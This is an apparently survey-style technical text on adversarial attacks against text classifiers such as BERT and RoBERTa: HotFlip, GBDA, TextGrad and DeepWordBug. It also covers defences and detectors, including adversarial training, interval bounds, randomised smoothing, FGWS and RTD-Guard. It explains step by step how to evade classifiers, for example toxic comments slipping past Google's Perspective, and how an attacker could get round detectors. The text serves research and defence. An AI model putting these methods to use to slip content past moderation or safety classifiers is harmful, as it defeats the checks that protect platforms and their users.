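Attacks built on masked language models still often change the meaning of the text. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) uses RoBERTa's proposals in a beam search that can also delete words, and reports a success rate above 99%. In a 2024 competition, however, human raters judged that only 7% of a sample of the team's texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. In one text, the claim that the band Rage Against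 the Machine "stopped being together" became "stopped being pants".

Fazla and colleagues suspect that the language model caused most of the changes in meaning and that deletions caused much of the nonsense. The sample contained only fact-checking texts, and 96% of them came from attacks on a classifier trained to resist such attacks, so it probably shows the method at its worst.

Some other recent papers still use very small panels of human judges. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), four people judged the label, meaning and naturalness of altered texts, and their ratings favoured the paper's own attack. In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025), three student annotators rated only coherence, fluency and grammar, so a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning could have received top scores.

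*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested how well people experienced in academic writing could find changes meant to mislead an automated peer reviewer. Even when they knew someone had tampered with a paper, they struggled to find the paragraph with the swapped synonyms. Participants in Dyrmishi's earlier study found about half of the changed words, but in texts of no more than 50 words.

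## HotFlip and other attacks that use the model's gradients

PWWS, TextFooler and the attacks built on language models have to submit a changed text to the victim model to find out what the change does. A white-box attacker can instead use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible change at once. These estimates can be wrong, and the earliest gradient attacks did worse at word substitution than testing the candidates directly. Later attacks that use gradients to adjust probabilities over many small steps did better but took longer.

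### One backward pass for every possible flip

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked classifiers that read text character by character. Such a classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the character present is 1 and all others are 0. Replacing symbol a with symbol b at position i therefore changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's entry from 0 to 1.

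Let J be the loss, a measure of the classifier's error that rises as the probability of the correct label falls. The gradient gives the slope of J for each entry, so the estimated effect of the flip is

ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ^(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ^(a).

HotFlip can rank every flip with one forward pass, which runs the classifier on the text, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. An attacker without gradients would have to submit each flipped text separately to measure every flip, which takes 19,000 submissions for a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 96. HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of flips, because either one shifts the remaining letters of the word by one place.

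In an invented example, the alphabet is a, b and c, the text is "ab", and a classifier with two labels gives the correct label a probability of 0.80.

| Position | Slope for a | Slope for b | Slope for c | Estimated effect of each flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (now a) | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | to b: +0.3; to c: −0.3 |
| 2 (now b) | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.4 | to a: +0.7; to c: +0.8 |

By this estimate, the best flip turns "ab" into "ac". If J is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, J should rise from 0.22 to 1.02, which corresponds to a probability of 0.36.

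HotFlip uses beam search to choose several flips. With a beam width of two, it would keep "ac" and "aa", compute new gradients for both, and score each pair of flips by adding the two estimates. It recomputes the gradients after each flip because one flip can change the effect of the next. A search of width b for r flips needs about b·r forward and backward passes.

Each estimate still assumes that the loss rises at a constant rate all the way from one symbol to another. But a neural network's loss is usually curved, and the slope describes only a tiny step away from the current text, while a flip is a full jump. Running the classifier on "ac" might give a probability of 0.60 and on "aa" 0.30, so the flip ranked second would fool it and the one ranked first would not.

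Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, tested a remedy called HotFlip+ on a toxic-comment classifier. HotFlip+ uses gradients only to shortlist flips, then runs the classifier on each one. It needed an average of 3.2 flips per comment, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam width of ten and 13.8 with a width of one. However, it took 2.8 times as long as the width-ten search. Much of the gap in flips comes from the roughly 15% of comments that consist mostly of repeated profanities. On the other comments, HotFlip+ averaged 1.66 flips, compared with 2.16 for HotFlip with a width of ten and 2.24 with a width of one.

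### HotFlip on news and film reviews

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News with a network that builds a vector for each word from its letters. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters but could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. With a beam width of ten, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even counting only wrong labels given with at least 0.9 confidence. With a 0.5 confidence threshold, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about the centenary of Soweto changed the predicted label from "World" (57%) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

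Crowdworkers' median accuracy was 87.49% on 300 original items and 85.71% on 300 items altered by HotFlip, so the edits seldom hid the topic. The comparison with a black-box attack is less informative. It shows only that HotFlip beats random character changes, and a stronger query-only attack would have tested its changes more systematically.

HotFlip worked much less well on whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a CNN trained on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They required the old and new words to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they excluded function words and other forms of the same word. Under these rules, they could make adversarial examples with one or two changes for only 41 sentences, or 2% of those the CNN had classified correctly. In one, a critic called "Enigma" a "good" name for an obtuse film, and changing "good"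 to "terrific" made the CNN classify the negative review as positive.

The HotFlip paper attributes the difference to how the networks represent words. A network that reads letters computes a vector even for a misspelling, and that vector may be close to that of an unrelated word. After a flip turned "local" into "loral", for example, its nearest neighbours included "moral" and "coral". BERT reads subword tokens, so it has no gradient for a single letter, and HotFlip's character version does not apply to it directly.

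### GBDA: optimising a table of probabilities

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) optimizes a probability distribution over texts instead of searching for individual flips. Its gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) uses a table Θ with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the victim model's vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities. At the start, the original token's entry in each row is 12 or 15 and all others are 0. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, that gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%. The attack then adjusts the table by gradient descent until texts drawn from it tend to fool the victim.

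Drawing a token is an all-or-nothing choice, which has no useful gradient. GBDA therefore replaces it during optimisation with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation:

π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T).

Here g is random noise that replaces the random draw of a token, and T is a temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible and their entries, with noise added, are 2 and 1. At T = 1 their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. At T = 0.1 the first token's weight is more than 0.999, which is almost the same as selecting only that token. The victim model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embedding vectors, so the gradient can pass back through this average to the table.

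GBDA minimises the average, over such draws, of

ℓ + λ_lm · NLL + λ_sim · (1 − R).

The first term, ℓ, falls to zero once the victim scores a wrong label above the correct one by a set margin. NLL measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so penalising it discourages broken sentences. R is BERTScore, which compares each original token with the most similar token in the altered text, using context-dependent vectors. The two λ values weight the penalties but don't impose hard limits, so the attack can produce a less similar text if it fools the victim. After 100 rounds of optimisation, GBDA draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first that the victim mislabels.

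The table shows the attack's results against BERT when it had access to BERT itself and when it had access only to GPT-2, a different language model trained for the same task.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | After, reading BERT | Similarity | After, reading GPT-2 only | Similarity | Queries to BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 0.82 | 8.8% | 0.69 | 107 |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.7% | 0.92 | 2.6% | 0.83 | 43 |
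| IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% | 0.92 | 8.5% | 0.92 | 116 |

The GPT-2 version could submit up to 1,000 texts to BERT instead of 100, which may be why it did better on Yelp. The attacker checks BERT's label after each text, so this is not a pure transfer attack. The query counts leave out the optimisation on GPT-2, and the attacker needs labelled data to train that model. The result is still serious for deployed classifiers because the attack needs no scores. The same GPT-2 tables worked against RoBERTa, lowering its accuracy on IMDB from 95.2% to 17.4%.

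HotFlip's edits also transfer to other models. Gil and colleagues trained a network to imitate HotFlip's attack on their own classifier, then used it against Google's Perspective service, whose model they could not inspect. After the edits, Perspective no longer labelled 42% of 136 toxic comments as toxic.

The similarity figures for GBDA come from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which is poor at detecting a few wrong words, and some of the published examples change the facts. In a report on European Union membership, the attack changed "accession talks with Turkey" to talks with "Barcelona". In an entailment example, it changed "no assigned value" for a pesticide limit to a "varying" one, and the classifier switched from contradiction to entailment, which may well be the correct label for the new sentence.

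GBDA can only replace tokens, not add or delete them. It also needs a language model with the same vocabulary as the victim model, so Guo and colleagues had to train one for BERT. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) had used the Gumbel technique to train a network that proposes replacements. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) applied it to misspellings. Its attack, CWBA, splits a vulnerable word into subword tokens and optimises replacements for them, with penalties for changes in appearance and length.

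### A method borrowed from images

DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the classifier scores two labels equally. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) adapts it to synonym substitution. The attack picks the word with the highest saliency, takes the victim model's internal vector for the whole text and uses DeepFool to find the nearest boundary point. It then tries each WordNet synonym and keeps the one that moves the vector furthest in the direction of that point. It repeats these steps with the next word until the label changes.

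On IMDB, Meng and Wattenhofer's geometry-based attack fooled an LSTM on 99.09% of the reviews, compared with 84.09% for PWWS, and replaced fewer words (2.97% against 3.79%). On AG's News with a CNN, the success rates were almost equal, at 86.49% and 85.95%, but the new attack replaced 16.33% of the words and PWWS 10.01%. Both attacks targeted the same models, but Meng and Wattenhofer ran PWWS on only 1,000 texts per dataset because it was slow. Their attack also recomputes saliency after every replacement, unlike PWWS, so the geometry may not account for all of the improvement.

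Crowdworkers rated how similar the altered texts were to the originals, from 1 to 5, with some identical pairs included as a check. Altered film reviews scored 3.40, but identical pairs scored only 4.13. For news items the scores were 3.29 and 4.96, so readers noticed the changes more clearly in the news items, which were shorter.

### Gradients compared with queries

In *TextGrad*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) provide the best test of what gradients add. They gave three attacks replacement words from the same kind of masked language model and let each change up to a quarter of the text. The attacks were a greedy search that only queries the classifier, HotFlip, and their own method, TextGrad. TextGrad assigns probabilities to the positions it might change and to the candidate words for each position. At each of 20 steps, it samples 20 texts from these probabilities, averages their gradients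 and uses the result to adjust the probabilities. The table gives the success rates.

| Dataset and victim | Greedy search, queries only | HotFlip | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 87.79% | 56.07% | 93.51% |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 91.12% | 23.30% | 96.45% |
| MNLI, BERT | 88.17% | 54.44% | 94.08% |
| AG's News, BERT | 60.35% | 49.27% | 74.51% |
| AG's News, RoBERTa | 62.35% | 52.08% | 75.19% |

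HotFlip did worse than the query-only search in every comparison, so access to the model's gradients is no advantage to an attacker who relies on a single linear estimate per change. TextGrad's lead over the greedy search was largest on news. On SST-2 (a two-label version of SST), its lead also grew when few changes were allowed. With a limit of 5% of the words, TextGrad succeeded on 31.56% of the texts, compared with 18.04% for the greedy search. The conditions were not perfectly equal, because TextGrad could restart up to ten times but also had to pass additional filters for antonyms and part of speech.

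The advantage over query-only attacks in general is smaller. BBA, which chooses its queries with a statistical model of earlier results, scored 74.70% against BERT on AG's News, slightly above TextGrad. TextGrad took 3.65 seconds per text on SST-2, compared with 1.03 for TextFooler and 11.44 for GBDA. Many of TextGrad's successes may also be invalid. According to *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the TextGrad study reported that 56.5% of its attacks changed the meaning.

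No fair comparison exists between GBDA and the other attacks. The query counts that Guo and colleagues list for BERT-Attack and TextFooler exactly match those published with BERT-Attack, which suggests that they copied the results from tests on a different BERT model. Hou and colleagues ran GBDA without the 25% limit that applied to the other attacks. GBDA's success rate against BERT on AG's News was about 97% in the original paper, 70.28% in Hou's test and 42.09% in Abad Rocamora's. Different penalty strengths probably explain much of this variation. The altered texts had an average similarity of 0.82 in the original test and 0.93 in Abad Rocamora's.

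Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed Charmer, a query-only attack that edits single characters. Against the same BERT model, it succeeded on 98.51% of the news items, compared with 85.85% for TextGrad. Those two attacks make different kinds of edits, so the gap does not isolate the effect of gradients. CWBA is a closer match because it also produces misspellings. It succeeded on 86.72%, but it made more than four times as many character edits as Charmer and took 174 seconds per text instead of 9.

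Recent tests of gradient attacks have mostly used older methods as baselines. A2T, which ranks words by gradient instead of by deletion, appears in two papers from 2026 with opposite results. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, it lowered BERT's accuracy on MR from 84.24% to 59.76%, while BAE lowered it to 36.49%. A2T needed fewer queries, 17.7 per sentence compared with 63.1 for BAE. In *WADBERT*, a classifier of malicious web requests resisted four query-only attacks, including TextFooler and BAE, reasonably well. It was less resistant to a version of A2T that takes its replacements from a masked language model. Within each paper, the attacks followed different constraints, so neither result shows what the gradients contributed. *WADBERT* also warns that an altered web request may no longer be valid or malicious.

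*PivotAttack* (2026), which introduces a label-only attack, still cites HotFlip, GBDA and TextGrad as its examples of white-box methods. *SPARTA* (2025) reused GBDA outside text classification, to attack models that locate the part of an image that a phrase describes. Choosing the settings alone took about 31 hours on 24 high-end GPUs.

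## Training against synonym swaps and proving that none succeeds

The simplest defence against a known attack is adversarial training. The classifier's owner runs the attack on the training texts, gives the altered texts their original labels and retrains the classifier on the original and altered texts. The measured benefit differs across the papers that introduced the main synonym attacks. Ren and colleagues found that adding PWWS examples raised accuracy both on clean texts and under attack. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT with TextFooler examples and raised its after-attack accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues also retrained BERT on MR but found no significant gain in robustness when they averaged the results over five random seeds.

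The two MR results are closer than they seem. If BERT's clean accuracy stayed near 86%, TextFooler still succeeded on about 78% of the texts after Jin's retraining. Two networks trained on the same data can differ in robustness if they start from different random seeds, which set their initial parameters, so a seven-point gain is less convincing when it isn't averaged over several seeds.

### What later tests of adversarial training found

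Two later studies used the same method, adding PWWS examples equal to 10% of the training set to the original data. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, attacked 200 texts per dataset, and Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, attacked 1,000. The table gives accuracy under a new PWWS attack, first for the normally trained model and then for the retrained one.

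| Dataset and victim | Wang and colleagues | Wang and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-CNN | 4.4% → 5.3% | 13.5% → 10.5% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 2.2% → 3.6% | 26.3% → 29.3% |
| AG's News, word-CNN | 37.5% → 52.0% | 67.5% → 77.1% |
| AG's News, LSTM | 30.0% → 56.0% | 63.0% → 72.8% |
| Yahoo! Answers, word-CNN | 10.3% → 12.5% | 28.8% → 26.8% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 21.1% → 22.9% | 29.1% → 39.3% |

Both studies found clear gains on short news items and almost none on long IMDB film reviews, where an attacker has many more combinations to choose from. BERT, which only the first study tested, gained more on IMDB than the older networks did, rising from 40.7% to 52.2%. Clean accuracy on IMDB rose slightly in the first study and fell slightly in the second.

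Wang and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because the attacks are too slow to produce enough examples. Another of their experiments points to a second reason, that the attack can find new examples after the network has learned to handle the old ones. On AG's News, the retrained word-CNN correctly labelled 86.5% of the PWWS examples built against the normally trained one, but its accuracy was only 52.0% when PWWS attacked it directly. A test that reuses old examples will therefore make adversarial training look much better than it is.

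Adversarial training works better when the adversarial examples are updated as the model changes. A faster variant does this by using gradients at each training step to pick synonyms that approximately maximise the current model's error. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested this variant on IMDB with a genetic attack. A CNN's accuracy under attack rose from 2.0% to 72.0%, while its accuracy on clean text fell by about three points. An LSTM's accuracy under attack rose only from 0.0% to 32.0%. The evidence as a whole suggests that a single set of old examples gives little protection on long texts and that continually renewed examples can give a lot, though not for every network.

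### Interval bounds

Even if a classifier is highly accurate under attack, a better search might find word swaps that make it fail. If 20 words in a text have five substitutes each, there are 6²⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ variants, too many to test. Certification instead uses a calculation that covers all of them at once.

Two groups, led by Robin Jia and Po-Sen Huang, applied interval bound propagation (IBP) to word substitution in 2019. IBP starts from a table that lists the allowed substitutes for each word. For each position in the text, it records the smallest and largest value of each coordinate across the vectors of the original word and its substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains all of these vectors.

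IBP then passes the box through the network one layer at a time. For a layer that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, IBP finds the lowest possible sum by taking the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. The highest possible sum uses the opposite ends. If an activation function only rises, as tanh does, IBP can apply it directly to the two ends. At the last layer, IBP has a range for each label's score. If the correct label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, no combination of substitutes can flip the prediction.

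The method can fail to certify a safe text. In an invented example, three interchangeable words are each represented by a vector of two numbers, and a positive score means the classifier chooses the correct label.

| Word | Vector | Score (first number minus twice the second) |
|---|---|---|
| good | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.7 |
| fine | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.1 |
| decent | (0.5, 0.0) | 0.5 |

All three words give the correct label. But the box runs from 0.5 to 0.9 on the first coordinate and from 0.0 to 0.3 on the second, so the lowest score under IBP is 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1. This is the score at the corner (0.5, 0.3), where there is no word. Such errors grow as the box passes through more layers.

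To keep the ranges narrow, developers train the network on its worst possible scores as well as its ordinary ones. This lowers accuracy on clean texts. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the word-CNN's clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 88.7% to 78.6% with IBP training, and the LSTM's on Yahoo! Answers fell from 71.6% to 51.2%. They left BERT out of their IBP tests because the bounds are too loose for such large models.

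### What a certificate covers

Between certified accuracy and after-attack accuracy lies true robust accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and that no allowed change can flip:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ after-attack accuracy.

If IBP certifies 600 of 1,000 reviews and the best available attack leaves 720 correctly labelled, the model's true accuracy under synonym swaps lies between 60% and 72%. The range narrows when a better attack lowers the upper limit or a tighter proof raises the lower one.

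All three figures must refer to the same texts and the same allowed changes. Zhou and colleagues showed how much the allowed changes matter by running the genetic attack with and without its language model, which removed 65% of the candidate words on average. One defended LSTM's accuracy under attack was 40.5% with the language model and 8.1% without it. Its certified accuracy therefore could not exceed 40.5% for the smaller set of changes or 8.1% for the larger set.

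A certificate also applies only to the words in its synonym table. It covers every combination of those words, but not other synonyms, misspellings, inserted words or rearranged sentences. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) note in *S-GBT* that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym set, which is often unrealistic.

Zhou and colleagues filled their table with each word's eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. Chiang and Lee found that few of a word's 30 nearest neighbours are dictionary synonyms. The nearest eight probably include a larger share of synonyms, but a certified classifier may still have to ignore some real differences in meaning.

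### Random synonyms and a vote

Randomised smoothing gets its guarantee from a vote over many altered copies of a text, so it does not need to calculate bounds inside the network. SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu introduced in 2020, applies the idea to synonyms. It makes many copies of the input, replaces each word in every copy with a random draw from that word's pool of related words, and outputs the label the classifier gives most often.

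The proof depends on how much the pools overlap. Suppose every pool holds 100 words, and a word's pool always shares at least 95 of them with the pool of any allowed substitute. If an attacker changes one word, 95% of the random draws at that position are the same as before. If he changes r words, the two sets of random copies overlap by at least 0.95ʳ. The probability of any label can therefore change by at most

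ε = 1 − 0.95ʳ.

Suppose a two-label classifier chooses the correct label for 90% of the random copies. After nine substitutions, ε is 0.37, so the correct label still has a probability of at least 0.53 and wins the vote. After ten, ε is 0.40 and the lower limit is just under 0.50, so the proof fails, although the classifier may still be right. With more than two labels, the proof requires the correct one to lead the runner-up by more than 2ε.

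The calculation uses only the classifier's outputs, so it applies to BERT as easily as to a small CNN. But the classifier must process many copies of each text. The defence also estimates the 90% from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

Random replacement alone is not enough to make a classifier robust. Zhou and colleagues tested a simple version, listed as "random synonyms" in the table below, that replaces every word at random during both training and use. Their own method, the Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), mixes the vectors of a word and its neighbours in random proportions. It also trains on neighbours of neighbours, because once an attacker has swapped a word, the mixing starts from the new one. During training, it searches for the mixtures that cause the largest errors. The table gives accuracy on IMDB.

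| Defence | CNN: clean | CNN: PWWS | CNN: genetic | LSTM: clean | LSTM: PWWS | LSTM: genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 18.1% | 2.0% | 89.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 72.1% | 72.0% | 85.6% | 35.4% | 32.0% |
| IBP | 79.6% | 76.3% | 70.9% | 76.8% | 72.2% | 64.3% |
| Random synonyms | 88.9% | 27.2% | 13.3% | 89.7% | 37.7% | 8.1% |
| DNE | 87.9% | 82.3% | 76.5% | 88.2% | 82.3% | 77.2% |

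DNE was the most accurate under both attacks and lost only about two points on clean text. Zhou and colleagues do not report a certified accuracy for DNE or IBP, so the table shows only upper limits on their worst-case accuracy. A stronger attack could lower both methods' figures, but if it uses only swaps from the synonym table, it cannot lower IBP's below the share of texts that IBP can certify.

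Wang and Wang had much more success with random synonyms. Their method replaces a random share of the words during both training and use, and their LSTM scored 82.2% on IMDB under the PWWS attack. The two versions differ in how many words they replace, but the choice of attack may also affect the scores. Wang and Wang tested their method against PWWS and two weaker attacks, none of them genetic. In Zhou's tests on SNLI, BERT with random synonyms scored 72.7% under PWWS, the best result of any defence, but only 27.0% under the genetic attack.

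### S-GBT and its "certified" accuracy

S-GBT (smooth growth bound tensor) limits how sharply a network's output can respond to its input. For each output i and input coordinate j, a number M_ij bounds the slope everywhere in the allowed region. This part comes from an earlier method called the growth bound matrix (GBM). S-GBT adds numbers T_ijk, which bound the curvature, or how fast the slopes change. If a substitution moves the coordinates of the input by δ, then

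|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σⱼ M_ij |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ T_ijk |δⱼ| |δₖ|.

Training adds the sums of M and T to the usual error as penalties, which pushes the network towards small slopes and low curvature.

Adding the curvature term cannot tighten the limit, although Bouri and colleagues describe the result as tighter certified robustness. M already bounds the slope at every point between the two inputs, so the first sum is a valid limit on its own. With one coordinate, M = 0.5, T = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, the slope alone limits the change to 0.25, and adding the curvature term raises the limit to 0.30. The extra term therefore cannot certify any additional texts, though the curvature penalty may still help to train a more robust network.

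The paper's main result is 90.7% accuracy for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers under PSO, an attack that takes its candidates from HowNet. The paper calls this "certified robust accuracy", but it is not certified in the usual sense because it measures accuracy under a particular attack. The figure also covers only texts that the CNN labelled correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so about 57% of all texts would be labelled correctly under attack. The undefended CNN had a clean accuracy of 72.6%.

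By the same calculation, GBM alone would reach about 49% on Yahoo! Answers, so S-GBT still leads there. With the CNN on IMDB, S-GBT scored higher than GBM under PSO (92.3% against 84.3%), but its clean accuracy was lower (79.4% against 90.2%). Of all reviews, S-GBT would therefore label about 73% correctly and GBM about 76%.

Even S-GBT's lead on Yahoo! Answers is uncertain. In the paper's table, every rival defence scores lower under attack than on clean text, but S-GBT scores higher under attack in ten of twelve cases. This could happen if the rivals' figures cover all texts and S-GBT's cover only correctly labelled texts. In that case, GBM's 67.3% on Yahoo! Answers would beat S-GBT's 57%.

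### One code for each group of synonyms

The synonym encoding method (SEM) of Wang and colleagues removes the differences between synonyms before the text reaches the classifier. It goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word. A word without a code takes the code of its closest coded synonym, or becomes its own code if none of its synonyms has one. Any of its synonyms that still lack a code then get the same one. A word's synonyms are its ten nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, excluding any more than 0.5 away.

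If "good", "fine" and "decent" share a code, the classifier receives the same input whichever word the writer uses. Swapping one for another therefore cannot change the label, and no calculation is needed to prove it. But close synonyms can still have different codes. If "okay" and "fine" do, an attacker can change the input by replacing "fine" with "okay".

On IMDB, BERT with SEM scored 89.5% on clean text and 89.3% under each of three attacks. Without SEM, its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 40.7% under PWWS. SEM protected BERT less well on other datasets, where accuracy fell from 94.1% to 88.5% on AG's News and from 76.2% to 66.8% on Yahoo! Answers. On IMDB, the word-CNN with SEM fell from 86.8% to 71.1% under PWWS. IBP scored slightly higher under that attack, at 72.5%, but had much lower clean accuracy.

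These tests favoured SEM, because Wang and colleagues built every method's synonym sets from the same counter-fitted vectors. Bouri and colleagues, who describe PWWS as using WordNet, list a lower score of 62.2% for a CNN with SEM on IMDB. The models also differ, so the different synonym source may explain only part of the gap.

Merging synonyms also discards information. To test whether this matters, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in AG's News items with arbitrary words, and a CNN lost only 2.4 points. But news topics are an easy test because a few wrong words rarely hide the subject, whereas sentiment can depend on a single adjective.

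### Detecting rare words

A detector tries to recognise altered texts without changing the classifier. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that synonym attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones. In PWWS attacks on a RoBERTa classifier for IMDB, the average natural logarithm of a word's frequency in the training data was 6.9 for the original words and 4.4 for their substitutes, so the typical substitute was about 12 times rarer.

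The FGWS detector finds words whose frequency is below a threshold. It replaces each one with the most frequent of its WordNet synonyms and nearest embedding neighbours, then runs the classifier again. If the probability of the predicted label falls by more than a set amount, FGWS flags the text. In one example, PWWS had changed "smart" and "sweet" in a film review to "impertinent" and "odoriferous", and RoBERTa labelled the review negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS restored both original words, and the label returned to positive with 99.9% confidence.

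FGWS detected 76.4% of PWWS's successful adversarial examples on IMDB and wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered reviews. On SST-2 it detected 65.6% and wrongly flagged 11.4%. These false alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If one review in 100 were adversarial, then at the IMDB rates FGWS would flag about 76 adversarial reviews and 921 unaltered ones in every 10,000.

An attacker who knows about FGWS can avoid rare words. Mozes and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment that allowed attacks to use only substitutes as frequent as the original words. The attacks became much weaker because they had fewer candidates, and the researchers left for future work whether FGWS would catch those that still succeeded. The restriction may weaken attacks less when a language model, rather than a dictionary, supplies the words.

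### Detecting replaced tokens

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use a model that has already learned to spot replacements. ELECTRA is a language model trained in two parts. A generator replaces some of the tokens in a text with plausible alternatives, and a discriminator learns to tell which tokens are original. RTD-Guard uses the discriminator without further training, in four steps:

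1. The discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It submits the original and masked texts to the victim and compares the probabilities of the label first predicted.
4. It flags the text if the squared difference is above 0.09, which corresponds to a shift of 0.3.

In a news item about an email scam, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT assigned the item to "World" with a probability of 0.54. After masking, BERT assigned "Sci/Tech" a probability of 0.96, so "World" had at most 0.04. The squared difference between the two "World" probabilities is at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

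Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with FGWS on attacks against BERT. The table shows the share of adversarial examples each detector catches when it wrongly flags 10% of unaltered texts.

| Attack | AG's News: FGWS | AG's News: RTD-Guard | IMDB: FGWS | IMDB: RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 91.0% | 98.1% | 88.2% | 98.1% |
| TextFooler | 82.4% | 97.5% | 84.6% | 98.5% |
| BAE | 65.0% | 98.1% | 62.1% | 98.0% |
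| TFAdjusted | 64.1% | 100% | 72.6% | 96.3% |

FGWS did worst on BAE and TFAdjusted, whose substitutes are less likely to be rare. RTD-Guard detected nearly all examples from every attack, including the strictly filtered ones from TFAdjusted. It was also faster, taking 35 seconds for 2,444 news items, while FGWS took 78. But with 10% false alarms, it would have the same practical problem as FGWS wherever attacks are uncommon.

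The examples came from a ready-made collection of attacks on an undefended BERT, so none was designed to evade RTD-Guard. An attacker who knew about the defense could download the same discriminator and reject any substitute it flags as suspicious. Zhu and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are fragile because they lie just beyond the decision boundary, but PWWS and TextFooler leave them there only because they stop at the first wrong label. An attacker could also keep changing words until the victim model assigned high confidence to the wrong label, and the resulting example might survive the masking of five tokens.

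## Typo injection: DeepWordBug, TextBugger and spelling correction

Misspellings avoid the main objection to synonym attacks, which is that they can change the meaning of the text, because a reader who recognises the intended word still understands it. No synonym certificate covers them. A spell checker may undo the edits, however, so Ren and colleagues left misspellings out of their PWWS study. Later experiments only partly support that reasoning, since a corrector can undo most ordinary misspellings but an attacker can look for the ones it gets wrong.

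### What a typo does to the input

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) illustrates typo injection by changing "this film has a special place in my heart" to "this film has a special plcae in my herat". People read such sentences with little trouble, and the paper cites a psychology experiment in which swapped letters slowed reading by only about 11%. A classifier's input, however, depends on how it divides text into units.

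A word-level model looks up each word in a dictionary. "Plcae" has no entry, so the model represents it with the single vector it uses for all unknown words, and the classifier no longer receives "place" as part of the review.

A subword model such as BERT might split the typo "herat" into "her" and "at". *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokeniser affects language models, found that tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to such noise than those that use small pieces, which divide a misspelt word in much the same way as the correct one.

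When a typo swaps two letters, a character-level model receives the same letters in a different order. In a network that processes three letters at a time, "heart" is split into "hea", "ear" and "art", but "herat" is split into "her", "era" and "rat".

### DeepWordBug

DeepWordBug, the attack that Gao and colleagues introduced, is score-based and black-box. It ranks the words by importance, then misspells them in that order. Let F be the victim's probability for its original prediction. Gao and colleagues tested four ways to score the word xᵢ in a text of n words:

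- The replace-1 score is the drop in F when a marker for an unknown word takes the place of xᵢ. PWWS uses the same measurement as its saliency.
- The head score is F(x₁…xᵢ) − F(x₁…xᵢ₋₁), the change when the text up to that point gains the word.
- The tail score is F(xᵢ…xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁…xₙ), the same comparison for the rest of the text.
- The combined score is the head score plus λ times the tail score, where λ is a fixed weight.

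The review "This is definitely my favorite restaurant" shows how the word "favorite" is scored, using invented probabilities. If "This is definitely my" has a 0.60 probability of being "positive" and adding "favorite" raises this to 0.85, the head score of "favorite" is 0.25. If "restaurant" alone has a probability of 0.55 and "favorite restaurant" has 0.90, the tail score is 0.35. With λ = 1, the combined score is 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60.

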